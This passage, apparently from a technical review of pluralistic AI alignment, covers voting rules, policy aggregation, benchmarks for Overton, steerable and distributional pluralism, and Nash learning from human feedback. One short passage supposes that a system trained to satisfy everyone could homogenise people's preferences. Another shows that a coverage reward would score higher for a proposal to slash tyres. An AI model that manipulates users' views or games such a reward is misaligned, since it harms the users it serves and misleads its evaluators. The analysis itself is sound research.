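Suppose each restaurant suits exactly one of the five friends and there are 20 dinners. If each friend gets two suitable dinners in the first ten and two in the next ten, the score is $2^5\times4^5$, or 32,768. If the first ten are split 4, 3, 1, 1 and 1 but everyone still ends with four, the score falls to 12,288. If one friend gets nothing in the first ten, the score is zero, even if everyone ends with four. An evaluator who checked only at the end would give all three sequences the same score, while checking after every dinner would give them all zero, because four friends have had nothing after the first dinner.

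In the simplest version of Klassen and colleagues' idea, each person is satisfied a fair share of the time, which they describe as closely related to distributional pluralism. But matching frequencies does not guarantee that everyone gets a turn. If the assistant drew one of the five friends at random before each dinner, there would be a 48 per cent chance that at least one of them went without a suitable restaurant over ten dinners. To avoid this, the assistant must remember whose turn it is and sometimes plan ahead. In earlier work, Klassen and colleagues had trained a system with an explicit memory that could handle some fairness measures of this kind, but they say that more work is needed.

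This form of pluralism suits a group that keeps making decisions together. It is less useful to users of a chat assistant, because a tenant who gets one-sided advice about rent gains nothing when a landlord gets the opposite advice a week later.

Klassen and colleagues mention two other ways time matters. People can have preferences about order, such as dessert after the main course, that no score for a single moment can express. Their opinions can also change, and an AI system may influence the change. Because less diverse preferences are easier to satisfy, a system trained to satisfy everyone could have an incentive to make people's preferences more alike. A test that measured only satisfaction would count this as success. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* later extended the question from the people a system serves to the people who judge it. A scoring guide that is pluralistic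 for one population of evaluators may not be for another, a problem the paper leaves open.

### Voting on whole policies

The restaurant example uses a product of satisfaction counts, which means comparing how much different people have gained. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, looked for a rule that avoids such comparisons in systems that make a series of decisions. In this field, a policy specifies what a system does in every situation, possibly with some randomness. People agree on how the world responds to each action but have different reward functions, so they prefer different policies.

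Adding people's reward functions together and choosing the policy with the highest total gives more influence to people whose rewards happen to have a larger scale. Doubling every number in one person's reward function can change which policy wins, even though it does not change which policies that person prefers. Someone who infers rewards from behaviour cannot tell the original function from the doubled one.

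Rankings do not have this problem, but there are too many policies to rank. In the paper's experiment, a system has six possible actions in each of 243 situations, which allows about $10^{189}$ policies even without randomness. Alamdari and colleagues solve this with geometry. They describe each policy by how often it leads to each combination of situation and action, which turns the set of all policies, $\mathcal{O}$, into a solid shape with many dimensions. The share of its volume that a person likes no more than a given policy then replaces the policy's place in a ranking. If $J_i(\pi)$ is the average reward of policy $\pi$ to person $i$, this share is

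$$F_i(\pi)=\frac{\mathrm{vol}\{\pi'\in\mathcal{O}: J_i(\pi')\le J_i(\pi)\}}{\mathrm{vol}(\mathcal{O})}.$$

The Borda score of a policy is the sum of these shares over all the people. A stricter criterion, quantile fairness, depends on the smallest share. Alamdari and colleagues proved that there is always a policy that gives every person a share of at least $1/e$, or about 37 per cent, however many people there are and however much they disagree.

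The proof uses the shape's centre of gravity. Branko Grünbaum proved that any flat cut through this point leaves at least $1/e$ of the volume on each side. Each person's reward defines such a cut, which separates the policies that the person likes less than the central one from the rest. The central policy therefore meets the guarantee for everyone. But it does not depend on people's preferences, so the researchers instead search for the policy with the highest guarantee.

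No method can guarantee a higher share than this in every case. If three people each object to a different one of three actions, the best possible guarantee is 44 per cent, and it falls towards 37 per cent as the numbers of people and actions grow. The paper illustrates the limit with people who each want a different action, but that case allows a higher share. With three such people, a policy that takes each action a third of the time gives everyone 56 per cent.

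The experiment simulated five warehouses that can develop problems, with an inspector who can visit one at a time. People cared about different warehouses and had reward functions on different scales. The researchers measured inequality with the Gini index, which is zero when everyone does equally well, and averaged the results over ten simulated settings:

| Rule | Gini index, 5 people with one warehouse each | Gini index, 10 people with random sets | Geometric mean of rewards, 10 people |
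|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Best for the worst-off | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Borda | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Highest quantile guarantee | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.65 |

Maximising the total gave almost no weight to one person. The quantile rule produced the most equal results, and the Borda count's results were nearly as equal, although nobody designed it to be fair.

The comparison is somewhat biased toward the new rules. The researchers rescaled each person's rewards from 0 to 1 when they measured the results, but they applied the rules based on totals and minimums to the original scales. Adding up the rescaled rewards would also have stopped people with larger scales from dominating, but the experiment did not test this. It is therefore better evidence that using raw rewards is dangerous than that volumes are superior.

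Volumes also depend on how a designer describes the actions. Suppose a system decides each day whether to ban cars or charge a fee, and one resident wants only bans and another only fees. Banning cars on half the days gives the highest quantile guarantee. If the designer lists the fee twice under different names, the volume of policies with many fee days grows, and the rule then chooses a ban on only 29 per cent of days. Near-copies therefore affect this rule as well as the Borda rule, though in a different way.

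### Samples of people and issues

Developers cannot ask everyone about everything, whichever rule they choose. Qiu's *Representative Social Choice* (2024) studies what conclusions a sample can support. Qiu presented it in Vancouver as a contributed talk, and NeurIPS's *Contributed Talk* (2024) does not mention an award for it.

In Qiu's model, the data consist of randomly drawn pairs of a person and an issue, much like the comparisons in RLHF. A mechanism uses these to choose an answer to every issue, but only from a restricted set of combinations, $\mathcal{C}$, such as those that a language model of a certain kind can produce. If every issue has two possible answers, a sample $S$ reflects the population to within an error $\epsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, when

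$$|S|\ \ge\ \frac{c}{\epsilon^2}\,\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{C})\Big(\log \mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{C})+\log\tfrac1\epsilon+\log\tfrac1\delta\Big).$$

Here $c$ is a constant and $\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{C})$, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures how flexibly the mechanism can fit arbitrary data. A more flexible mechanism needs a larger sample, because it can match the opinions of the people in the data without matching anyone else's. Halving the error requires a little over four times as much data.

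A larger sample does not remove the conflict between axioms. Qiu proved that when issues have three or more answers and any combination of rankings is allowed, no mechanism can satisfy probabilistic versions of unanimity and independence together with a convergence condition. That condition roughly requires results to stabilize as the sample grows. A second theorem covers issues whose answers constrain one another and identifies the cyclic structure that makes the conflict unavoidable.

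Qiu's guarantee for two-answer issues also relies on a narrow measure of representation, the average share of the population that agrees with the chosen answers. If people split 55 to 45 on every issue, a model that always gives the majority's answer scores 0.55. A distributionally pluralistic model, which gives each answer as often as people do, averages only 0.505. A developer who maximised this measure would therefore have a statistical guarantee of representing the population, even though the model never gave the answer that 45 per cent of people preferred.

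## Building and testing the three forms, 2024 to 2026

Four months after the roadmap defined the three forms, *Modular Pluralism* (Feng, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) presented a system with a separate mode for each. Later projects, including *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (2025), used the system as a baseline.

### One main model and six small ones

Feng and colleagues wanted a method that would work with commercial models, whose parameters outsiders can't change. They left the main model as it was and trained six smaller community models on news or social media text with a left-wing, centrist or right-wing slant. When a user asks something, each community model writes a comment. The next step depends on the form of pluralism:

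- In Overton mode, the main model summarises all the comments in one answer.
- In steerable mode, the main model picks the comment that best reflects the requested attribute and bases its answer on that comment.
- In distributional mode, the main model reads each comment separately and gives a probability for every possible answer. The system then averages the results.

If $d_i(y)$ is the probability of answer $y$ after the comment from community $i$, and $w_i$ is that community's share of the population, the average is

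$$d(y)=\sum_i w_i\,d_i(y),\qquad \sum_i w_i=1.$$

Suppose the city has three communities: one with 45 per cent of the population that favours the ban, one with 30 per cent that favours no change and one with 25 per cent that favours the fee. If each community's comment leads the main model to give that community's option a probability of 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each, the system recommends the ban 41.5 per cent of the time, no change 31 per cent and the fee 27.5 per cent.

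The result depends on how the designer divides the population. Wu and Bodhwani point out that if all communities have equal weight, splitting one in two can increase its influence even if nobody's opinion changes. In the city example, using separate models for cyclists and pedestrians, who both want the ban, would raise their side's weight from a third to a half. Adjusting the weights also cannot recover a view that no community model expresses.

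The system improved on ordinary prompting for all three forms, though the models it used are now old. The test of the steerable form was whether the main model's most likely answer to an OpinionQA question matched a given group's most common answer. ChatGPT's score rose from 53.1 to 56.4 per cent. This test rewards stereotyping, because a model that always gives each group's most common answer gets full marks.

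For the distributional form, ChatGPT's average Jensen–Shannon distance from national survey results fell from 0.435 to 0.316. With a main model without alignment training, it fell further, to 0.274, consistent with evidence that such training narrows a model's answers. The improvement was largest for the United States and smallest for Nigeria, probably because the community models had learned mostly from American text. Adding a model trained on descriptions of African cultures reduced the distance for Nigeria and Kenya.

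A second distributional test was based on the assumption that a model should split its probability evenly between two actions in any morally ambiguous scenario, regardless of what people think. It used no survey data.

For the Overton form, Feng and colleagues used an entailment model, which tests whether one text implies another, to count how many of the values listed in *Value Kaleidoscope* each answer reflected. Their system covered up to 50 per cent more values than the best alternative, but its coverage was still low. With ChatGPT as the main model, it covered about 29 per cent of the listed values, or 38 per cent after the researchers added community models for the cultures of different continents.

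Much of the loss occurred when the main model summarised the community models' comments. The entailment model detected only 51 per cent of the comments in the final answer, and it could not match about a third of the answer's sentences to any comment.

### Rewarding a model for covering more views

Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, trained a single model to give several perspectives without being asked. They built its training data from ValuePrism, the dataset behind *Value Kaleidoscope*. They rewrote each entry as a sentence that begins "In the perspective of", names a value and gives an explanation. They then removed near-duplicates and had a language model add perspectives until each situation had at least five. A language model wrote the resulting perspectives and people reviewed only the original entries, although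 the paper calls them human perspectives.

The model first learned the format from about 16,000 examples. It writes a list of perspectives followed by a summary for the user. In the next stage, it wrote a group of responses to each prompt, and training made those that scored above the group's average more likely. The score was roughly

$$R=1.5\,r_{\text{cov}}+0.3\,r_{\text{uniq}}+R_{\text{format}}.$$

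Here $r_{\text{cov}}$ is the share of reference perspectives that the response covers, and $r_{\text{uniq}}$ is the number of distinct perspectives in the response divided by the number it lists. The first two terms rise in steps to maximums of 1.5 and 0.3, and the format term is worth up to 0.2.

Measuring coverage requires deciding when two sentences express the same perspective. Fu and colleagues used a program to score the similarity of sentences, and paired a response sentence with a reference sentence only if each was the other's closest match and their similarity exceeded a threshold. They then removed both and repeated the search, so two paraphrases couldn't both get credit for the same reference. When they instead let each sentence match its nearest reference, the trained model's test score on situations with five perspectives fell from 54.6 to 39.4.

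Suppose the reference list for the city's question has five perspectives, and a response lists four, two of which make the same point about air quality. The response covers three of the five perspectives, and three of its four entries are distinct. Ignoring the steps, and with full marks for format, it scores 0.9 + 0.225 + 0.2 = 1.325. Replacing the repeated point with a fourth reference perspective raises the score to 1.7. Replacing it with a proposal to slash drivers' tyres also raises the score, to 1.4, because the proposal is distinct and the formula does not penalise views missing from the reference list, so in Wu and Bodhwani's terms the reward measures coverage but not validity.

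The uniqueness term did keep the model from raising coverage just by writing more. Without it, responses kept getting longer during training but added few new ideas.

Fu and colleagues used an entailment model to score each answer out of 100 for how well it expressed the reference perspectives. A trained version of Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters averaged 47.2, while the same model scored 27.3 when simply told to give several perspectives. OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.4, given such an instruction, and *Modular Pluralism*, rebuilt around a newer main model, both scored 39.2. The trained model's score fell from 57.8 on situations with five perspectives to 41.2 on those with ten.

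These comparisons favour the trained model because it had learned from the same collection and the same style of sentence as the test. Its advantage over GPT-5.4 disappeared on a benchmark built from other questions, where it scored 0.428 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.441.

### Asking people whether an answer represents them

That benchmark comes from Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*. They recruited 1,208 people to match the population of the United States by age, gender, ethnicity and political party. The benchmark has 60 questions, of which 15 are political and 45 cover subjects such as work, religion and family. Each participant answered three of them and did three things for each question:

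1. They wrote a short statement of their own view.
2. They read answers from eight language models and rated from 1 to 5 how far each represented their perspective.
3. They voted on at least ten statements by other participants, choosing agree, disagree or neutral.

The researchers used the votes to sort participants into groups, each representing one viewpoint. A model's answer covers a viewpoint if that group rates it at least 4 on average, which means "mostly represented". The score for a question is the fraction of viewpoints covered.

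On gun control, for instance, the votes produced six viewpoints. An answer that covered only two of them, support for stricter laws (61 per cent of participants) and one mixed position (5 per cent), would score 2/6, or 0.33. A second version of the score weights each viewpoint by the share of participants who hold it, and would give the same answer 0.66.

The eight models scored between 0.35 and 0.41 on average. An answer that covered only one viewpoint per question would score 0.17. If a viewpoint counted as covered when any model covered it, the score would rise to 0.69, so the models did not all miss the same views. When viewpoints were weighted by popularity, seven of the eight models scored lower than an answer that represented only the largest group would have.

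The method may undercount the viewpoints that the answers cover. Poole-Dayan and colleagues define a viewpoint as covered when most of its holders feel represented, but the test uses the holders' average rating. If three people in a group of five rate an answer 5 and the other two rate it 1, most feel fully represented, yet the average is 3.4 and the viewpoint counts as missing. Each question also had only about 60 respondents, so the result for a viewpoint held by 5 per cent of them depends on about three people's ratings.

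The ranking of models also depends on the questions. DeepSeek V3 came first overall but last on the political questions, where OpenAI's o4-mini came first. o4-mini had also come first in an earlier study by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, with 100 people and 30 questions. None of the eight models in the larger study is newer than spring 2025.

Testing a new model this way means asking hundreds of people to read its answers. Poole-Dayan and colleagues therefore had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro predict each participant's rating from the view that person had written and their ratings of other models' answers. On the political questions, its predictions were off by 0.66 points on average, compared with 0.70 for predictions that simply averaged the person's other ratings.

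They report a rank correlation of 0.88 between human and automated scores, but this overstates how well the automated judge performs. They replaced the human ratings for one model at a time, so seven of the eight scores in every ranking were still human. When Gemini's scores are used for all eight models, the correlation with the human ranking is only 0.26. The main cause is Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which people ranked seventh and Gemini ranked first. Without it, the correlation is 0.68. The human scores were close together, so small errors could change the order, but a developer choosing between similar models needs the correct order.

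The trained Qwen3 scored 0.428 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.441 on a modified version of the benchmark, with a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, as the judge. These scores are not comparable with the human scores, and the gap between the two models is too small to show which is better.

Other researchers build the list of viewpoints from text that people have already written. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes PluralEval, which extracts opinions from online discussions, groups them, and has a language model judge which groups an answer expresses. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) compares generated book reviews with human ones. When told to write as different readers, Gemini 2.5 mentioned 98 per cent of the topics that human reviewers raised. Coverage was considerably lower for whole perspectives, meaning the combinations of topics and opinions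 found in a single review. How pluralistic a model appears therefore depends on what the researcher counts as a view.

### Inferring a position from a few choices

Steerable pluralism requires someone to specify a perspective. Users may not be able to describe their own, but they can usually say which of two answers they prefer. Two methods from 2024 infer a user's perspective from such choices.

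Chen, Chen and colleagues call theirs PAL, short for pluralistic alignment. It represents every response and every user as a point in the same space, and assumes that people prefer responses close to them. A user's point $u$ is a weighted average of a few prototypes $p_1,\dots,p_K$ that all users share:

$$u=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k\,p_k,\qquad P(y\succ y')=\sigma\big(\|y'-u\|^2-\|y-u\|^2\big).$$

The developer learns the prototypes from many people's comparisons. For each new user, the developer then only has to find the weights, which takes far less data than fitting a new reward model.

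Suppose the space is a single scale of how far an answer restricts cars, with no change at 0, the fee at 1 and the ban at 3, and there are two prototypes, at 0 and 3. A new user prefers the fee to the ban, so the user's point is probably below 2, the midpoint between them. The user also prefers the fee to no change, which puts the point above 0.5, and to a fee twice as high, at 2, which puts it below 1.5. Anyone between 0.5 and 1.5 is closer to no change than to the ban, so the method can predict that the user is more likely to choose no change, even though the user never compared the two. A user at 1.2 would choose no change over the ban about 86 per cent of the time.

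Poddar, Wan and colleagues developed variational preference learning, which infers a range of likely positions instead of a single point. One network, the encoder, reads a user's comparisons $D_u$ and produces a probability distribution $q(z\mid D_u)$ over a hidden description $z$ of that user. A reward model then scores responses given $z$. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid D_u)}\Big[\sum\log\sigma\big(r(y^+,z)-r(y^-,z)\big)\Big]-\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid D_u)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

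The first part rewards correct predictions of the user's choices. The second part, whose strength is set by $\gamma$, keeps the description close to a standard distribution $p(z)$ unless the choices justify moving away from it. In the city example, the distribution would still be wide after one comparison and narrower after three, and the system could choose its next question to reduce the remaining uncertainty.

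Neither method needs to know a user's age, party or country, so two people from the same group can have different positions. But a position that predicts choices may not represent a set of values. If the user chose the fee because that answer was shorter, both methods could treat a preference for short answers as an opinion about cars. Wu and Bodhwani recommend checking whether inferred positions stay stable when the data change and whether they predict answers to new questions. They also recommend asking people to confirm any label researchers attach to them. They treat personalisation as a related but separate field, because a system can predict each user's preferences well without representing disagreement in the population.

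A developer can also skip the reward model and put the user's earlier answers in the prompt. *Spectrum Tuning* found that ordinary training to follow instructions often makes models worse at learning from such examples. In 76 comparisons between base models and their instruction-tuned versions, accuracy fell significantly in 35 and rose significantly in 7. The tuned versions generally did at least as well as the base models on questions with a single correct answer, so the problem seems to be with adjusting to a particular person or source rather than with using examples in general.

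### Copying an organisation's decisions

In *Whose Alignment?*, Weller and Barkett (2026) tested steering towards an organisation's policy. They asked whether a model weighs the facts of a case as the organisation does, since it could reach the same decisions for different reasons.

They described each case by a list of features and used logistic regression to estimate how strongly each feature affected the organisation's past decisions. They did the same for the model's decisions, then compared the two sets of weights:

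$$\cos\theta=\frac{\beta_{\text{org}}\cdot\beta_{\text{model}}}{\|\beta_{\text{org}}\|\,\|\beta_{\text{model}}\|}.$$

The result is 1 if the weights have the same proportions, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. If a bank weights income at 2, savings at 1 and nationality at 0, a model with weights of 4, 2 and 0 scores 1, and a model with weights of 0, 1 and 2 scores 0.2.

The first study used 1,000 decisions by the European Court of Human Rights on the right to a fair trial. Before receiving any guidance, ten models scored between −0.21 and 0.84 on how closely their weighting of case features matched the court's. Telling the models which features had mattered most to the court greatly improved the scores of some of the worst performers. Across models and prompts, the score had a correlation of 0.85 with accuracy, so how often a model agreed with the court was already a good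 guide to its score. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest score, but it had also extracted the features from the case files, which complicates the comparison.

In the second study, five models assessed consumer credit applications from a German dataset. Their accuracy was similar, between 44 and 54 per cent, but their policies differed greatly. DeepSeek-v3.2 approved 5.5 per cent of applicants and GPT-5.4-mini approved 68 per cent. Weller and Barkett conclude that accuracy can conceal which policy a model follows.

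The conclusion is sensible, but this result supports it only weakly. Half the applicants in the test set were good risks and half were bad, so a lender who approved people at random would be right about half the time, whatever share it approved. The models had nearly equal accuracy because none of them did the task well. Stronger evidence would be two models that agree with the bank on, say, 80 per cent of cases but give weight to different features.

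Whether a model uses the right features still matters for faithfulness, because a model that copies past decisions using the wrong ones may fail when circumstances change. But matching the weights doesn't fully establish faithfulness, because a linear formula captures only part of how judges reason, and two decision-makers can give a feature the same weight for different reasons.

The credit study also shows why faithfulness to past decisions may be undesirable. The bank had given about as much weight to an applicant's sex and marital status as to housing or property, and nearly as much to whether the applicant was a foreign worker. A perfectly steerable model would reproduce these weights. Before trying to raise the score, the organisation has to decide whether its past policy should be copied.

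### Training on many answers to the same question

To match a population's answers, a model has to learn from examples that vary. *Spectrum Tuning* assembled more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources, including surveys, ratings, poems and random draws from urns. Each training example starts with a description of the task, followed by many outputs from the same source in random order, such as one person's answers to a survey. The model predicts each output from the description and the outputs before it:

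$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{k}\log p\big(y_k\mid z,\,x_1,y_1,\dots,x_{k-1},y_{k-1},x_k\big).$$

Here $z$ is the description, and $x_k$ is the question or other input that goes with output $y_k$. As in a base model's training, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. From the first output, the model learns to spread its probability over everything that fits the description, and from the later ones it learns to adjust to the source. The model trains on the data only once, because repeated passes could lead it to memorise particular answers instead of their frequencies.

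The researchers trained three base models and tested them on seven datasets from sources not used in training. The table shows the average Jensen–Shannon divergence (the square of the Jensen–Shannon distance) from survey answers in GlobalOpinionQA. A lower value means a closer match to those answers.

| Model | Base | Ordinary instruction tuning | Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.094 | 0.270 | 0.077 |
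| Qwen3 14B | 0.088 | 0.274 | 0.090 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.108 | 0.163 | 0.091 |

Across seven datasets, the method improved on the base model in 10 of 21 comparisons, matched it in 10 and did worse in one. The gain was modest over base models but large over the instruction-tuned models that people normally use. The researchers calculated the divergence after discarding invalid answers, so it doesn't reflect the improvement in the share of valid answers. Base models gave only about half of their probability to valid answers, while the new models gave them more than 90 per cent.

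On 22 tasks with many correct answers, like those that might come up in brainstorming, the trained Gemma also produced more varied answers. From a description alone, it gave an average of 40.5 different valid answers in 100 attempts, compared with 6.2 for the better of the two existing versions.

The resulting models are less useful as assistants. They generally scored lower than instruction-tuned models on standard tests of ability and often ignored requests for an answer of a particular length. The researchers think that giving the best single answer and reproducing a range of answers may conflict so fundamentally that they require separate models. If so, a company could offer one model for advice and another for simulating surveys.

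### What each score relies on

Some of these scores come directly from people's answers or decisions, while others depend on another model's judgement:

| Score | Evidence from people | Part played by another model |
|---|---|---|
| Overton: value coverage in *Modular Pluralism* | People reviewed a machine-written list of values | Decides whether an answer expresses each value |
| Overton: Fu and colleagues | The same list, after further machine editing | Supplies the training reward and the test score |
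| Overton: Poole-Dayan and colleagues, main study | 1,208 people rated answers | None |
| Overton: Poole-Dayan and colleagues, automated version | Written views and ratings of other answers | Predicts each person's rating |
| Steerable: *Modular Pluralism* on OpinionQA | Survey answers by group | None |
| Steerable: Weller and Barkett, court study | The court's decisions | Extracts the features of each case |
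| Distributional: *Spectrum Tuning* on GlobalOpinionQA | Survey answers by country | None |

Of the three forms, researchers can measure the distributional one best, provided the question is multiple choice and a good survey exists. Even a good survey gives only an estimate. If 45 of 100 randomly chosen residents support the ban, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so researchers can't reliably tell whether a model that recommends the ban 45 per cent of the time matches residents' views better than one that does so 40 per cent of the time. Wu and Bodhwani also warn that a model can come close to every country's answers and still flatten the differences between countries. If 60 per cent of people in one country and 40 per cent in another support a policy, a model that gives 50 per cent for both is only 10 points off each time but shows no difference between them. For free text,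 a person or program must first decide which answers count as the same.

Researchers can measure the steerable form better for some perspectives than for others. When a group has survey data, researchers can compare the model's answers directly with the group's. For a philosophy or a professional role, people or a model must judge whether an answer is faithful, and the judge may share the stereotypes the test is meant to detect.

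The Overton form is the hardest to measure because no survey supplies a list of reasonable answers. The human study by Poole-Dayan and colleagues comes closest to measuring it, but it measures only whether people feel represented. An answer could include an unreasonable view without scoring lower, as long as the participants' ratings stayed the same. In a complete test, participants would also say which views in an answer they consider defensible.

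Research effort has gone mostly to the other two forms. Wu and Bodhwani identified 29 papers that combine one of the three forms with a defined human population, though they don't claim to have found every such paper. They counted 18 cases for the distributional form, 16 for the steerable form and 4 for the Overton form, with some papers counted more than once because they cover several combinations. None of the four Overton cases compares what different countries or groups consider reasonable. Wu and Bodhwani propose a benchmark that would put the same question to several well-sampled groups, collect possible answers, and record which ones each group finds defensible. In the city, it could show whether residents over 65 consider a ban a reasonable policy that they oppose or think it should not be on the list at all.

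## 2025 and 2026, voting rules that preserve disagreement

A model that matches a population's answers applies a voting rule, even if its developers only meant to reproduce a survey. Suppose each of $n$ residents answers a question with the option they like best, and write $t_i$ for resident $i$'s first choice. Distributional pluralism then requires the model to give answer $y$ with probability

$$P(y)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[t_i=y],$$

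where the term in the sum is 1 if $y$ is the resident's first choice and 0 otherwise. The same formula describes drawing one resident at random, each with probability $1/n$, and adopting that resident's first choice. Social choice theorists call this rule random dictatorship. What they know about it therefore applies to distributional pluralism too, including its faults.

### One voter drawn at random

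In the city's vote on cars, random dictatorship picks the fee, the Condorcet winner, only a quarter of the time. Otherwise it picks an option that a majority ranks below the fee, because it uses only the first choice on each ballot.

In return, the rule gives nobody a reason to lie. A resident's ballot only matters if the draw selects it, and then the resident gets whatever it names. Naming $y$ instead of the true favourite $t_i$ changes the resident's expected utility by

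$$\frac{1}{n}\big(u_i(y)-u_i(t_i)\big),$$

which is never positive. If the city instead counted first choices and the ban won with 45, the 30 residents who want no change could do better by claiming to want the fee, which would then win by 55 to 45. Under random dictatorship, the same lie would only replace a 30 per cent chance of their favourite with a 30 per cent chance of their second choice. The rule also never picks an option that everyone ranks below another, and listing the fee twice under different names would leave its total probability at 25 per cent.

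Theorists call a rule strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, take random dictatorship as their main example of a strategyproof way to align a model. They study systems whose decisions affect many people, such as one that allocates kidneys, and assume that each decision is a choice between two options. As in the work on unanimity, a person's utility is a weighted sum of an option's features. If $d_z$ is the difference in features between the two options in case $z$, and $q_z$ is the probability that the model picks the first, they summarise the model by its average impact:

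$$\psi=\mathbb{E}_z\big[d_z\,(q_z-\tfrac12)\big].$$

A person with weights $\theta_n$ then gains $\theta_n\cdot\psi$ compared with tossing a coin in every case. Two models with the same impact are equally good for each person on average, even if they decide particular cases differently. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can have the same impact as a random dictatorship, exactly or as closely as the developer likes, so the developer doesn't need to train a separate model for every person and draw one each time.

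They also prove that ordinary RLHF can amount to a random dictatorship. This requires that raters always choose the option they prefer, that each rater is as likely to label one comparison as another, and that the training comparisons resemble the cases the model will face. The model must also pick each option with the probability that its fitted scores predict, without the sharpening that strong optimisation adds. The result holds because a reward model's errors cancel out, which is also the condition behind the Borda theorem. Over its two contests in the city's vote, the fee wins 62.5 per cent of the time, whether the model chooses according to the fitted scores or a randomly drawn resident chooses.

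That figure is far above 25 per cent because the drawn resident chooses between two options at a time, so their second choice counts whenever their favourite isn't one of the two. The result therefore doesn't make RLHF distributionally pluralistic on questions with three answers. Majority vote is also strategyproof when there are only two options. But Allan Gibbard proved in 1977 that, with three or more outcomes and no limits on what people may prefer, random dictatorship is the only strategyproof rule that also respects unanimous agreement.

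Securing honest answers can greatly reduce welfare. Suppose 99 people would each gain one unit if a system allowed something and one person would lose 200. A random dictatorship allows it 99 per cent of the time, although forbidding it has the higher total. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this loss can be arbitrarily large. When they tested the rule on people's choices about kidneys, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses, it lost only a limited share of the best achievable total. In the chatbot data, which came from 2,387 people, some people did worse under the rule than they would have from a coin toss. The same was true under RLHF and under a rule that maximises total welfare. Only a rule with an explicit floor for each person prevented this, and it somewhat lowered the average.

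### Lotteries that no other lottery beats

Random dictatorship is an example of a lottery, a probability distribution over options. One can hold a vote between two lotteries by drawing an option from each and asking which the population prefers. In the city's case, a model that always recommends the fee beats the random dictatorship, with an expected 58 per cent of the votes. A maximal lottery is one that no other lottery beats in this way. Write $M(y,y')$ for the margin by which $y$ beats $y'$, the share who prefer $y$ minus the share who prefer $y'$. A lottery $p$ is maximal if

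$$\sum_{y}p(y)\,M(y,y')\ge 0\quad\text{for every option } y'.$$

Checking single options is enough, because another lottery's result is an average of theirs.

If there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery picks it every time. It mixes options when majorities form a cycle. Suppose a different 100 residents vote as follows:

- 40 rank the options A, B, C;
- 35 rank them B, C, A;
- 25 rank them C, A, B.

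A beats B by 65 to 35, B beats C by 75 to 25 and C beats A by 60 to 40, so the margins are 0.30, 0.50 and 0.20. For the lottery to tie with each option, its gains and losses against that option must balance:

$$0.20\,p_C=0.30\,p_B,\qquad 0.30\,p_A=0.50\,p_C,\qquad 0.50\,p_B=0.20\,p_A.$$

The solution is $p_A=0.5$, $p_B=0.2$ and $p_C=0.3$. These differ from the shares of first choices, which are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. The percentages below show how often each rule picks each option in the two elections:

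| Rule | City's vote: A, B, C | Cycle: A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| Random dictatorship | 45, 25, 30 | 40, 35, 25 |
| Borda, or RLHF with very strong optimisation | 0, 100, 0 | 0, 100, 0 |
| Maximal lottery | 0, 100, 0 | 50, 20, 30 |

In the cycle, Borda always picks B, while the maximal lottery picks B less often than A or C. The lottery's probabilities are also a poor measure of public support. In a cycle of three, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so A would become more likely to win if more people came to prefer B to C.

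Voters can also gain by lying under maximal lotteries. In the city's vote, suppose the 30 residents who want no change falsely rank the ban second and the fee last. The ban now beats the fee by 75 to 25, the fee still beats no change by 70 to 30, and no change still beats the ban by 55 to 45. The maximal lottery for this cycle picks no change 50 per cent of the time, the ban 40 per cent and the fee 10 per cent. If the 30 residents had voted honestly, the fee, their second choice, would have been certain to win. For a resident in this group who values no change at 10, the fee at 2 and the ban at 0, the lie raises expected utility from 2 to 5.2.

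### Training towards the lottery

An assistant has far too many possible responses for anyone to write out the margins and solve the equations. Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues published in 2024, approaches the same goal by training. It replaces the reward model with a preference model that takes two responses and predicts what share of people prefer the first. Two policies, meaning two versions of the language model, then compete, and training looks for the policy with the best result against its strongest opponent:

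$$\pi^\star\in\arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\pi'}\ P(\pi\succ\pi').$$

$P(\pi\succ\pi')$ is the chance that a random person prefers a response from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$. Both sides have the same options, so neither can guarantee itself more than half the votes. When neither can do better by changing its policy, they are at a Nash equilibrium, hence the name. For a single prompt with a fixed list of responses and no penalty for moving away from the starting model, the result is a maximal lottery. Hollender and Kraiczy trace the idea to 2015 work on choosing between options by repeated comparison, and before that to Peter Fishburn's 1984 paper on maximal lotteries.

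In practice, developers train the model against opponents made from its own earlier versions. In the cycle, a model that always answers B would lose to one that always answers A, which would lose to one that always answers C, which would lose to the first. Only a model that mixes its answers can avoid being beaten by another. The 2026 survey by Halpern and colleagues reports that the equilibrium still exists and is unique with the usual KL penalty.

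A single reward scale cannot represent a cycle of preferences, so the preference model keeps information that RLHF loses. But the trained model's answers vary only if majority preferences form a cycle. Two answers cannot form a cycle, so on a question with only two, Nash learning without the KL penalty always gives the majority's answer, however small the majority.

### How much average utility a method can lose

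Neither method observes how strongly people feel, so either could choose an answer that leaves people worse off on average than another would. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured how badly this can go. They regard a high average as a minimal requirement for pluralistic alignment. A method's distortion is the ratio between the best average utility that any permitted policy could achieve and the average that the method achieves, in the worst case over all populations:

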